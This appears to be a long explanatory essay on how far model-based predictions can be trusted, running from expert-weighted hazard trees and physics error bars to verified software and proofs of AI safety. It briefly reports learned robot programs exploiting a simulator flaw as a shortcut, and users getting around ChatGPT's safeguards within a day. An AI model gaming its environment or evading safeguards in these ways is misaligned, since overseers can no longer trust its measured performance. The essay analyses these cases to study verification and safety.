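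In an invented tree, experts give weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two models of earthquake frequency, A and B, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two models of ground shaking, C and D.

| Path | Weight | Yearly chance of damaging shaking |
|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.42 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A, D | 0.18 | 3 in 10,000 |
| B, C | 0.28 | 2 in 10,000 |
| B, D | 0.12 | 10 in 10,000 |

The weighted average is about 2.7 in 10,000. Nearly half of it comes from the last path, so the result depends heavily on how much weight the experts give an unpopular combination. Real trees can be very large, and one for California had 21,600 branches.

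The committee on seismic hazard wanted the final result to represent the uncertainty of the whole informed scientific community, roughly defined as the average of the experts' uncertainties. The National Academies panel that reviewed this advice liked the committee's method of guiding discussion among experts. But it thought that judgement might be at least as valid as a formula for combining their opinions, and that the recommended statistics were sometimes more sophisticated than the data warranted. Ake, Munson and colleagues have since updated the process in guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

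The National Academies panel preferred to show the average hazard according to each expert, so that an owner could see how much the experts differ. It admitted that this, too, is only a substitute for knowing how the estimate might change in future. As the panel noted, using the spread this way implies that new evidence may prove one of the present experts right, but that may not happen.

The same difficulty affects the weights on models. If no path through the tree is true, every path has zero probability of being true, so a weight cannot be that probability. An expert might instead mean the probability that a model is the best on the list. The weighted average would then describe what the best available model is likely to predict, which may be quite different from what the ground will do. In the discussion printed with Draper's paper, the statistician David Spiegelhalter advised colleagues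 to worry less about the probabilities of models and focus more on their consequences.

### Choosing weights for their predictions

An average can predict well even if its weights have no clear meaning. The tutorial *Bayesian Model Averaging* reports better predictions of new data in its examples. According to the National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), averaged weather forecasts are generally more accurate than those of any single model, and their stated uncertainty is more reliable. One reason is that errors in opposite directions cancel. Forecasters also have plenty of relevant observations for adjusting the weights.

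Stacking chooses the weights for predictive success alone, so it does not require the true model to be on the list. It works in three steps:

1. Leave out one observation, fit each model to the rest, and record the probability that each model gives to the missing observation.
2. Repeat this for every observation.
3. Find the weights w_k, none negative and adding up to 1, for which the combined prediction scores best.

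In the version that Yao and colleagues recommend, the score to maximise is

(1/n) Σ_i log [ Σ_k w_k p(y_i | all the other data, M_k) ]

One test compares model averaging with stacking on data from a bell curve centred on 3.4, using eight candidate curves centred on the whole numbers from 1 to 8. As the data increase, model averaging puts all its weight on the curve at 3. With unlimited data, stacking would give a weight of about 0.6 to the curve at 3 and 0.4 to the one at 4. The resulting mixture has nearly the right centre but is slightly too wide, since no mixture of these curves can reproduce the true one.

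Each copy of the curve at 4 added to the list increased that curve's share under model averaging, and the predictions got worse. Stacking was unaffected, because a duplicate adds no new predictions to combine. This matters whenever research groups develop several models from the same original, since an average may count what is essentially one model many times.

In another test, the outcome depended on 15 inputs, but each of the 15 models used only one of them. Stacking predicted better than the other six methods at sample sizes from 5 to 200. Averaging did poorly even when a model with all 15 inputs was included, because the weights in averaging depend on the width of each model's prior over parameter values. If a prior is already very wide, making it ten times wider hardly changes the model's predictions but divides the model's weight by about ten.

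*A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) proves that, with enough data, stacking gives the best Bayesian prediction in M-complete problems. The proof relies on a true distribution, so it does not extend to M-open problems, although other researchers have used stacking there with good results. Stacking also needs observations that resemble the case to be predicted. Five of Draper's shuttle models gave almost the same predictions at the temperatures of earlier flights, so their success there gave little basis for choosing among them at 31°F.

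### When every model has the same gap

No choice of weights can add an effect that all the models leave out. Suppose three analysts predict how long the basketball takes to fall 60 m. One assumes constant gravity, another lets gravity weaken with height, and a third allows for the Earth's rotation. If all three leave out the air, their predictions will agree to within a hundredth of a second, at about 3.50 seconds, but the ball will land 0.79 seconds later.

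Climate forecasters cannot check their predictions for the end of the century. They often treat the models from different research centres as noisy versions of the real climate. The National Research Council objects that these models are just the ones that happen to exist, and that the calculations typically ignore how the models depend on one another. The stated uncertainty usually shrinks as more models are added, but even infinitely many models would not make up for gaps in climate physics.

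Suppose that each of 20 models has a shared error and an individual error, both with a standard deviation of 1 degree. Averaging the models largely cancels the individual errors but leaves the shared one, so the error of the average has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/20), or 1.02 degrees. The differences between the models reflect only the individual errors, so an analyst who treats the models as independent will report √(1/20), or 0.22 degrees. Adding more models brings the reported figure closer to zero even though the actual standard deviation stays above 1 degree.

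Berger and Smith (2019), in *On the Statistical Formalism of Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the dependence among climate models as very high, because even independently built models share some weaknesses. For example, no climate model in 2018 represented mountain ridges well, so the rainfall they simulated near ridges was unrealistic. Berger and Smith suggest that groups develop models in isolation for 10 or 20 years and then compare the long-range predictions. If the predictions diverge, at least some of the models must be wrong, and the differences help to show how uncertain the answer is, but models that agree could still share the same flaws.

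### Scenarios that nobody listed

Nuclear risk analysts list the events that could start an accident, work out how each might develop, and add up the probabilities. Completeness uncertainty is their term for the possibility that the list leaves something out. An omitted scenario adds nothing to the total, however likely it is. If the listed scenarios add up to a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident per year, and the analysts have missed one with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, the true risk is 11 times the calculated one. Averaging over rival models of the listed scenarios would not reveal the omission.

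Wrong assumptions about a system's surroundings can hide such scenarios, and Roy and Oberkampf consider these assumptions hard to identify. The environment may be normal, abnormal (as in a fire) or hostile (as in an attack). Hostile environments are especially difficult because an attacker can search for conditions that the designers did not consider. A complete system is also a hard case when its parts have only been tested separately. Roy and Oberkampf note that analysts sometimes run simpler models with different assumptions to find sources of uncertainty they have overlooked, but these models can introduce or remove important uncertainties.

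An analyst could set aside some probability for "other". Draper asks how much anyone should have reserved for the oil embargo of 1973 several years before it happened, and where in the range of prices to put it, and concludes that the problem has no solution. Berger and Smith answer only the first question. They suggest that experts state the probability of a "big surprise", meaning that the real system behaves in a way no current model can capture. If that probability is 20%, the prediction becomes

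0.8 × (the model's distribution) + 0.2 × (any distribution at all)

Suppose the model gives a failure probability of 0.001 and there is a 20% chance of a surprise. The overall failure probability is 0.0008 if surprises never cause failure and 0.2008 if they always do. A decision that is acceptable across this range needs no further analysis. Even a 1% chance of a surprise puts the upper limit at about 0.011, eleven times the model's figure. For a claimed risk of 1 in 1,000 to be roughly right in the worst case, the chance of a surprise must be well below 1 in 1,000. Weather forecasters can estimate this chance from their archive of past forecasts and outcomes, but for a system with no such record, the estimate has to come from expert judgement.

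## How far off have models been when their predictions were checked?

Some fields have long records of stated uncertainties that researchers later checked. The longest comes from physics, where researchers publish a value with an error bar and others measure the same quantity far more precisely decades later.

Measurements, like predictions, depend on models. In 1912 the physicist Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching charged oil drops move through air. His calculation used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Fifteen years later the result turned out to be 0.6% off, three times its stated standard deviation.

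### Error bars in physics

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared 306 early estimates of particle properties with better values obtained later. A 98% confidence interval should miss the true value 2% of the time, but the intervals given with these estimates missed it 7% of the time. In seven smaller sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, between 7% and 57% of the intervals missed, with a median of 14%.

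Many experimenters based their error bars on the scatter of their own readings, which does not measure errors that affect every reading in the same way. Youden observed in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by many times the error either had estimated. A later list of his includes eleven estimates of the Earth's distance from the Sun made between 1931 and 1961. Only two came with a range that contains the modern value of 92.956 million miles.

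Recommended values of physical constants have also been off by more than their stated uncertainty, even though the experts who choose them compare many experiments and try to allow for every source of error. For about 25 years in the early twentieth century, the recommended speed of light was more than one standard deviation from today's value. An error that large should occur about a third of the time, so a single case would mean little, but this one persisted as new measurements came in.

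Laboratories have sometimes agreed with one another on a wrong value. Measurements of the speed of light between 1935 and 1941 converged on a value 17 km per second too low. Historians of physics call this a bandwagon effect. Experimenters probably search harder for mistakes when a result is unexpected, so the published values drift together. In another of Henrion and Fischhoff's examples, six measurements of a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well before 1973. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nothing in the experimental procedures explained the change.

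### How often large errors occur

Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, measured how far off the old values were in units of their own stated uncertainty:

x = (new value − old value) / stated standard deviation of the old value

In 1961, the recommended mass of the electron was 0.510976 MeV/c², with a standard deviation of 0.000007. By 1990 the recommended value was 0.510999, a change of 3.3 times the standard deviation stated in 1961. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed a bell curve, a value would be off by more than 2 standard deviations in either direction about 5% of the time, and by more than 4 less than once in 10,000 times.

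Shlyakhter calculated x for 79 properties of elementary particles, 185 magnetic moments of atomic nuclei and 76 measurements of how nuclei scatter neutrons. Between 15% and 30% of the values were beyond 2, and about 5% were beyond 4, which is about 700 times as many as the bell curve predicts. The pattern was similar for uranium in the soil around a former weapons plant at Fernald, Ohio, where lawyers had asked for about 200 samples to be measured again.

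Forecasts did worse. In 1973 the United Nations published high, medium and low projections of each country's population in 1985. Shlyakhter assumed the range from low to high had a 68% chance of containing the true figure, which was lenient because a higher percentage would have made the errors look larger. Many populations still ended up several standard deviations from the projection. The results were similar for projections made in 1983, 1985 and 1987 of US energy use and production in 1990. The 1987 projections were somewhat more accurate than those from 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, so they were just as overconfident.

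A simple argument can explain why large errors are so common. Suppose each error does follow a bell curve, but the true standard deviation is t times the stated one, and t varies from case to case. Some experts judge their uncertainty correctly (t = 1), while others underestimate it by a factor of three or four. Mixing narrow and wide bell curves gives a distribution with much longer tails than any single bell curve of typical width. Shlyakhter used a parameter u for how widely t varies above 1. When u is at least 1, the chance of an error of more than k stated standard deviations, for k of 3 or more, is roughly

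e^(−k / (0.7u + 0.6))

The best-fitting value of u was near 1 for the physical and environmental measurements and near 3 for the population and energy projections. The table applies the formula to both.

| Size of error, in stated standard deviations | Bell curve | Physical measurements (u = 1) | Population and energy projections (u = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0.3% | 10% | 33% |
| More than 4 | 0.006% | 5% | 23% |
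| More than 6 | 0.0000002% | 1% | 11% |

An interval that contains the truth 95% of the time must extend 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate under the bell curve, 3.8 when u is 1, and about 8 when u is 3. Shlyakhter therefore recommended widening new uncertainty estimates by a default safety factor based on the history of similar estimates. By these figures, the factor would be about two for a physical measurement and four for a projection of energy use. The method works only where such a history exists, and it assumes that future surprises will resemble past ones.

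Two estimates of how fast the universe is expanding differ by 4.4 standard deviations. Measurements of the distances to stars and supernovae give 74.0 ± 1.4 km per second per megaparsec. Extrapolating from radiation left over from the early universe, using the standard cosmological model, gives 67.4 ± 0.5. Cosmologists are debating whether the measurements contain an unrecognised error or the model's equations are wrong. *Hubble tensions* (2022) compares 163 earlier measurements of the expansion rate and finds that at least 15% to 20% had error bars that were too small. Judged by that record, a gap of 4.4 stated standard deviations is about as surprising as a gap of 2.1 would be if the error bars were accurate. It would occur by chance about once in 28 times.

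### One set of data, seven answers

A physical constant has one true value and can be measured repeatedly, but engineers often have to predict structural failure from a few tests and a simplified model. In 2014 Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for the US nuclear weapons programme, set a problem of this type to see how much the answers depended on who did the analysis.

The problem concerned a fictional company with 450 pressurised storage tanks around the world. One tank had exceeded a safety specification in a routine test but had not failed. The teams had to predict the probability of failure at the maximum load and advise the company whether to replace the tanks. They all received the same measurements and computer model. Hu reports in *The 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop* that seven teams responded and that their failure probabilities differed by orders of magnitude.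 Some advised replacing the tanks, some advised keeping them, and some reached no decision.

*Probability Bounds Analysis Applied to the Sandia Verification and Validation Challenge Problem* (Choudhary, Voyles and colleagues, 2016) describes how limited the teams' data and model were. The data came from six tanks. Nobody had measured the stress in the tank walls, which was the main quantity of interest, so the teams had to infer it from other measurements. The strength of the metal was known at only ten places, all on the tank that had exceeded the specification. The model covered only the cylindrical middle of a tank, not its rounded ends, and could not represent uneven wall thickness or damage. The tanks were 4 to 12 years old, and the teams had no information about corrosion or wear.

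This team, which included Roy and Oberkampf, used the same general method as for the wind tunnel. It concluded that the probability of failure could be as high as 0.0034 and that the tanks were unsafe. If that figure applied to every tank, one or two of the 450 would fail at maximum load. The team accepts that its approach gives wider uncertainties than usual, sometimes much wider, but argues that this is right when most of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

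Among the other teams, one combined Bayesian calibration with bias correction and machine learning, and another treated model validation as an economic question. *Summary of the 2014 Sandia V&V Challenge Workshop* (Schroeder, Hu and colleagues, 2016) compares the five published responses and notes that the teams' approaches differed significantly at every stage of the work. Each team had so little data that it had to fill the gaps with assumptions, which largely determined its answer.

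The range any one team reported was a poor guide to what another competent team would conclude from the same evidence, and a company that hired only one team would not have known this. The exercise cannot show which team was closest, because the tanks do not exist.

### Predicting where metal will tear

Sandia's fracture challenges compared predictions with real outcomes. The laboratory gave teams measurements of a metal's properties and the design of a test piece, and asked them to predict how the piece would deform and tear. The experimenters kept their results confidential until the predictions were in, so nobody could adjust a model to fit them.

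Thirteen teams took part in the first challenge, using methods from simple engineering calculations to simulations on several scales at once. *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* (Boyce et al., 2014) reports "a striking lack of consistency across research groups". Most teams could predict how the metal would stretch and harden, which engineers understand well, but they did not agree on a model for the failure itself. The test piece contained several holes, and the crack could take more than one path between them. No team allowed for small differences in dimensions between machined pieces.

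A second challenge in 2014 used a sheet of titanium alloy pulled at two speeds. The third used a 3D-printed stainless steel bar with internal cavities that ordinary machines could not have cut. Printed metal contains small voids and has a rough surface, which might have made this challenge the hardest of the three, but the organisers also supplied much more information, including X-ray scans of the actual test pieces. According to *The Third Sandia Fracture Challenge*, all the blind predictions correctly identified where the crack started and its general path, and the teams predicted the overall deformation and failure better than teams in the earlier challenges had.

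The printed bars were also easier to predict than expected. The holes concentrated the stress so strongly that random flaws in the metal hardly mattered, and every bar failed in the same way. The improvement therefore came from the easier test piece as well as from better methods and data.

### When the models err in the same direction

Computing every eddy in a turbulent flow is rarely practical, so most engineering calculations use an approximate formula for the eddies' average effect. These models work well where air flows smoothly along a surface, but much less well where it separates from the surface and swirls backward.

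In 2004 NASA held a workshop to test flow calculations against experiments, one of which used air passing over a smooth hump on a wall. The air separated behind the hump and reattached farther downstream. *Summary of the 2004 Computational Fluid Dynamics Validation Workshop on Synthetic Jets* (Rumsey, Gatski and colleagues, 2006) reports that the usual turbulence models predicted the point of separation fairly well but put the reattachment too far downstream, making the region of reversed flow typically about a third too long. The models underestimated how strongly turbulence mixes the air there. Finer grids do not correct this error, and comparing the models with one another would have underestimated it, because they were wrong in the same direction.

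Roy and Oberkampf believe that model-form errors often outweigh the others. They write that in "limited testing" of their method, model-form uncertainty was a dominant contributor to the total, even for relatively accurate models. As evidence they cite only their own textbook and a 2008 paper, co-written by Oberkampf, on a heat-transfer exercise. Their wind-tunnel calculation cannot support the claim because they invented its measurements. The turbulence and fracture results make it plausible that model-form error is often the largest part of the total, but nobody has surveyed enough predictions to say how often.

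### Bugs in software that had been proved correct

Formally verified software makes it possible to examine errors in assumptions separately from errors in reasoning. A computer has checked the proof that the program meets its specification, so if the program misbehaves, the fault should lie in something the proof assumed.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for such faults in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several computers even when messages arrive late or machines crash. They found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some crashed servers, and others returned wrong results to users.

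| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Proved protocol code | 0 |
| Unproved code that connects it to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

Most of the bugs were in the connecting code because it had to match what the proof assumed about the program's surroundings. For example, one server could lose data if the operating system reported an error while the server was reading its files after a restart. The proof covered crashes but assumed the files would be read back correctly. The specification itself can also be wrong, in which case a program can meet it exactly and still not do what its users need. A bug in a verification tool can make it report success without checking the proof.

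The zero in the table also matters. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed known bugs in similar systems without proofs and found mistakes in the protocols, so proof seems to have removed the type of error it was meant to remove. But 16 is only the number of bugs that one group found, and all three systems were research prototypes that had not had years of use to expose their faults.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes an earlier test, with a similar outcome, of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. The team generated random programs to test the compilers and reported more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, whose central stages come with a machine-checked proof. The team found errors in CompCert's unproved parts, but after about six years of processor time they had found no case where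 the proved stages produced wrong code.

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists what CompCert's users still have to trust, including the mathematical descriptions of the programming language and of the processor's instructions. If the description of an instruction is wrong, the compiler can produce faulty code even when the proof contains no error. Processors suit this approach unusually well because their manufacturers publish manuals describing what each instruction does.

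### Robots and vehicles outside the simulator

Developers have no specification that describes a robot's surroundings. They test robots in simulation because it is cheaper and safer than physical testing, and several groups have measured how well the simulated results match real-world performance.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory to make a virtual copy and ran the same robot navigation programs in both. With the simulator's original settings, the correlation between a program's success in simulation and its success on the real robot was only 0.18, so a better score in simulation was hardly any evidence of better performance in the laboratory. One reason was that the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, whereas a real robot tends to stop, and the programs had learned to use the sliding as a shortcut. After the researchers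 changed this and other settings, the correlation rose to 0.844.

The sliding robot shows how an optimised system can make a model's error worse. A person driving the simulated robot by hand might seldom have touched the walls, so the flaw would have had little effect. A program trained over millions of attempts finds the places where the simulator makes the task easier than it really is and learns to rely on them.

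In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues selected dangerous and safe encounters in simulation and repeated them with a real self-driving car on a test track. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, while 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. The simulator was therefore useful for finding cases worth testing. But about one in 15 of the cases that were safe in simulation were unsafe on the track, which is a high rate for a car that will meet thousands of such situations.

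Newer simulators can learn from video instead of relying on hand-written physics. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, compares a video-generating model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a two-armed robot's control program on five tasks. The simulator accurately predicted how the versions would perform relative to one another, including in scenes with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds. This ranking is enough for choosing between versions, but a safety claim needs the actual failure rate, and a simulator can rank every version correctly while overestimating or underestimating all of their failure rates.

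### How representative is the record?

Some of these cases are well known because something went wrong, so they may not be representative. Physicists remember the story of Millikan's oil drops better than the constants whose first error bars were right. The figures from Henrion and Fischhoff and from Shlyakhter are less affected by this problem because they come from whole compilations of measurements. Shlyakhter's selection even favours the experts. To exclude gross mistakes, the analysis dropped every case with an error of ten or more stated standard deviations, and it kept only 114 of the 164 countries in the population data.

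Overconfidence is not universal. Psychologists who study probability judgements have found that weather forecasters are quite well calibrated: it rains on about 30% of the days for which they give a 30% chance of rain. They make similar forecasts every day and soon learn the outcome. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 30% on 300 days can expect rain on about 90 of them, give or take 8. If the true chance were 50%, it would rain on about 150, so the error would show up within a year.

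Predictions of rare failures get almost no such feedback. Suppose the company with 450 tanks believes that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year. It should expect about one failure every 22 years. If the true chance is ten times higher, failures will average about one every two years, but the company still has a 64% chance of seeing none in the first year and about an 11% chance of seeing none in five years. An error in a claimed risk of one in a million could go unnoticed for as long as the tanks exist.

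Most of the record also comes from closed systems. The mass of the electron does not change between measurements, the only forces on a steel bar in a testing machine are those the machine applies, and nobody in these experiments was trying to make the prediction fail. The main exceptions are the population and energy projections, which depended on wars, policies, prices and people's choices. Shlyakhter found the greatest overconfidence in these projections, with u near 3 instead of 1. Two sets of forecasts are not enough to show that openness caused the overconfidence, especially since the forecasters never said what probability their ranges were meant to have.

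## Why does environment-model error dominate the risk left by a safety proof?

When programmers proved software correct, most of the remaining bugs occurred where the network, the disk or the operating system did not behave as the proof assumed. Some AI researchers have the more ambitious goal of proving that an AI system will not harm people. Such a proof has to rely on a model of everything that could turn the system's actions into harm, including what other people do. If that model is wrong, the system can still be dangerous even if the proof contains no mistakes.

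### The guaranteed-safe design

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs that begins from the limits of testing. Evaluators had examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. For AI systems as critical as aircraft or nuclear plants, the researchers want developers to provide a numerical guarantee, which takes three components:

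- The *environment model*, which they call a world model, describes mathematically what would happen in the world as a result of each output of the AI system.
- The *safety specification* states which of those outcomes are acceptable.
- The *verifier* is a program that tries to prove that the AI system meets the specification in the modelled environment. If it cannot prove that harm is impossible, it may still prove an upper limit on the probability of harm.

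In the simplest arrangement, every plan the AI system produces must pass the verifier before anyone carries it out. Nobody then needs to understand how the system arrived at the plan, which is a great advantage with neural networks.

The environment model has to cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification. How much this involves depends on the task. For an AI system that translates code between programming languages, the model needs little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker could do. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues include other road users' behaviour, the weather, the time of day, and people's preferences and aims. For a system that designs ways to stabilise the climate, the model has to predict how the climate would respond to untried interventions.

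### Claims about outputs and claims about outcomes

Suppose a company sells a machine that makes DNA to order. The company could try to prove that the machine will never make any sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens. Because this claim is only about the machine's outputs, the proof needs a description of the machine and its software but no biology, and the theorem would remain true whatever the sequences did to people.

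To prove that the machine will never make anything that causes disease, the company needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease, because whether this is true depends on what each sequence does inside a living cell. Dalrymple and colleagues propose such a model as the environment model for this kind of machine. This proof would be more useful than one based on a list of known pathogens, which cannot include a pathogen that nobody has designed yet.

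Other AI systems raise the same difficulty. A developer who knows nothing about a chatbot's users could prove that it never prints a certain word, but whether its advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances.

A claim about outcomes also needs a mathematical definition of harm. Young (2025) argues from information theory in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of such an ambiguous concept must be incomplete. The verifier can't detect a harm missing from the specification, just as it can't detect an effect missing from the environment model. In the calculations below, a "right" model therefore includes a specification that covers the harms people care about.

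Even a claim about outputs assumes something about the physical world. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware those systems ran on. But the company can at least inspect its own hardware, which it can't do for every body its DNA might enter.

### Six levels of environment model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to the environment model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if successfully built. Several levels use probabilistic causal models, which specify what causes what and with what probability. The right-hand column lists errors that could remain at each level.

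| Level | Environment model | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions are implicit in the training data and the design of the AI system | Any assumption, since nobody has written them down |
| 1 | A simulator learned from data, whose workings nobody can read | Anything the data did not show |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it takes established scientific models seriously enough | Causes that neither the data nor the scientists' models include |
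| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Whatever the experts overlooked |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the basic laws of physics | The starting conditions |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | The description of the AI system itself |

The ranking leaves out how likely anyone is to succeed, and for claims about harm that likelihood falls steeply toward the top. Level 5 suits claims about outputs but cannot work for claims about harm, because any action leads to disaster in some possible world. Only a system that did nothing could pass, and even that might fail.

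Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that engineers might mix levels within one design, modelling a system's sensors at level 5 and using a weaker model for its interactions with society. If the specification depends on the weaker model, the whole guarantee is only as reliable as that model.

### How one in a billion becomes one in a thousand

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a very low calculated risk is seldom a good estimate of the actual risk. Scientists who calculate that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening have assumed that their own argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and the chance of that is usually much higher than one in a billion. For a safety proof, the same reasoning gives a formula much like Berger and Smith's for a "big surprise":

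P(harm) = P(harm | model right) × P(model right) + P(harm | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

The verifier supplies only the first of these four numbers. Suppose it has proved that the probability of harm is at most one in a billion. The engineers are 99% confident in the environment model, and they think that harm would have a 10% chance of occurring if the model were wrong. Then

P(harm) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

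The total risk is about one in a thousand, a million times the proved bound. Lowering that bound from one in a billion to zero would reduce the total by only about one part in a million, while halving the doubt about the model would halve it. The proved bound and model error would contribute equally only if the doubt were about one in 100 million.

No model is exactly right, so Ord and colleagues ask whether a model is adequate, meaning that it predicts the relevant features of a system to the precision required. Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes but not for electrons in an atom. Here, an environment model counts as right if its errors are too small to break the proved bound.

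Environment-model error dominates the remaining risk because the proof makes the calculated risk so small. When the calculated risk is nearly zero, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the model raises the total. For ordinary risks, Ord and colleagues accept that such doubt could just as well mean the true risk is lower than calculated. Doubt also matters much less when the calculated risk is large. If the verifier had proved a limit of only 1 in 100, the same doubt about the model would raise the total from 1% to about 1.1%.

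The 1% and 10% are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for an advanced AI system. Still, 1% is not obviously pessimistic. In the tests of a self-driving car, about one in 15 of the cases that were safe in simulation turned out to be unsafe on the track. Ord and colleagues use the retraction rate of journal papers as a rough guide to how often published arguments fail, though many flawed papers are never retracted. One estimate puts the retraction rate between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

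The chance of harm if the model is wrong is even harder to estimate, and it depends on what the system can do. A wrong model of a thermostat's surroundings might leave a room cold, while a wrong model of a power grid's surroundings could leave a city without electricity. This dependence also answers the complaint that the formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because no safety argument is infallible. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

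Independent arguments can reduce the doubt. A safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, first argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. The study then argued that black holes stable enough to be dangerous would probably keep their electric charge and that, if so, cosmic rays would already have produced black holes which matter could trap. Finally, it argued that even if both arguments failed, the long lives of certain dense stars showed that such black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. A second argument adds little if it shares a flaw with the first, as with the two cooling pumps. For example, two models of the same city may well leave out the same thing.

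### What a machine-checked proof removes

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model that applies the theory to the case at hand, and the calculations. The argument is sound only if all three are adequate:

P(sound) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculations)

Mistakes in calculation are common. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. Roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened on Long Island, physicists calculated that its chance of producing a particle that could destroy the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument needed around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

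Formal verification handles this part of the problem very well. A proof may be extremely long and hard to find, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check it. In 2024, they described finding such proofs as highly specialised work, even for simple properties of software, and hoped AI would take it over.

AI now writes proofs of theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for years. According to an announcement quoted in Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic*, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in autumn 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean. The conjecture, from 2002, concerns how hard it is for computers to find even roughly good solutions to certain systems of equations. Yuen's *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes another OpenAI proof, of a result that Yuen had left open in 2016. Only a month earlier,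 Yuen had tried the problem on GPT-5.5, which made little progress.

Proof search is therefore less often the obstacle to a safety proof. AI can also help write environment models, but nothing comparable to a proof checker exists for them, because checking a model requires comparing it with the world, while a proof can be checked using only the rules of logic.

The safety argument for the collider on Long Island had a flaw that no proof checker would have caught. It relied on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had not survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected argument put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but the people who approved the collider could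 not have known that the flaw would turn out to be harmless.

### Errors that accumulate over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues do not ignore doubt about the model. In a footnote they give what they call a very simple way to include it. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and the environment model is wrong with a probability of at most ε (epsilon) at each step. If the AI system provably meets the specification in the model, then we should believe that it will do so in the real world with a probability of at least

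(1 − ε)^n

The table shows the results for ε = 0.0001. The last column gives a more cautious figure, 1 − nε, or zero where that is negative.

| Number of steps | (1 − ε)^n | 1 − nε |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0 |

A system that takes one step per second reaches 10,000 steps in less than three hours. To keep 99.9% confidence for that long, ε would have to be about one in ten million.

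Multiplying the probabilities of no error at each step is correct if ε limits the chance of an error at each step *given that none has happened so far*. If engineers know only the overall chance of an error at each step, they can guarantee only a probability of 1 − nε that n steps contain no error. Suppose a building switches to backup power exactly once in every 10,000 steps, at an unpredictable moment, and the environment model omits this switch. The chance of an error at any particular step is 0.0001, but every run of 10,000 steps contains one.

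Errors can also be correlated across steps. If there is a 0.0001 chance that the model has a flaw affecting every step, and otherwise it has none, the confidence is 0.9999 however long the system runs. Over 10,000 steps, the same ε is therefore compatible with any confidence from 0 to 0.9999. All these figures are lower limits on safety, since the model can be wrong at a step without causing harm.

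The footnote gives no method for estimating ε, but testing could provide an upper bound. If the model makes no errors in N independent test steps, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that ε is below about 3/N. Showing that ε is below one in ten thousand would take about 30,000 steps without an error, and a bound of one in ten million would take about 30 million.

This works only if the test steps are a fair sample of the steps the system will take in use. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues object to safety claims based on testing. They accept that a million miles of safe driving is good evidence about the next million in the same conditions, but not if the conditions change. A proof that takes its ε from tests depends on the same assumption.

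Engineers could instead calculate ε from a probability distribution over many environment models. But if all the models are wrong, more data will make the engineers confident in the least bad one, as happened with the machine with friction. They could also ask experts to estimate ε, but experts' stated uncertainties have often been too small, even for physical constants.

### Surroundings that nobody can list

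A small, steady ε is most plausible where engineers know what the system's environment contains. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) gives the example of device drivers, the programs a computer uses to control its disks and printers. A driver interacts with the rest of the computer through a well-defined interface, so the environment model has to cover only what can pass through that interface.

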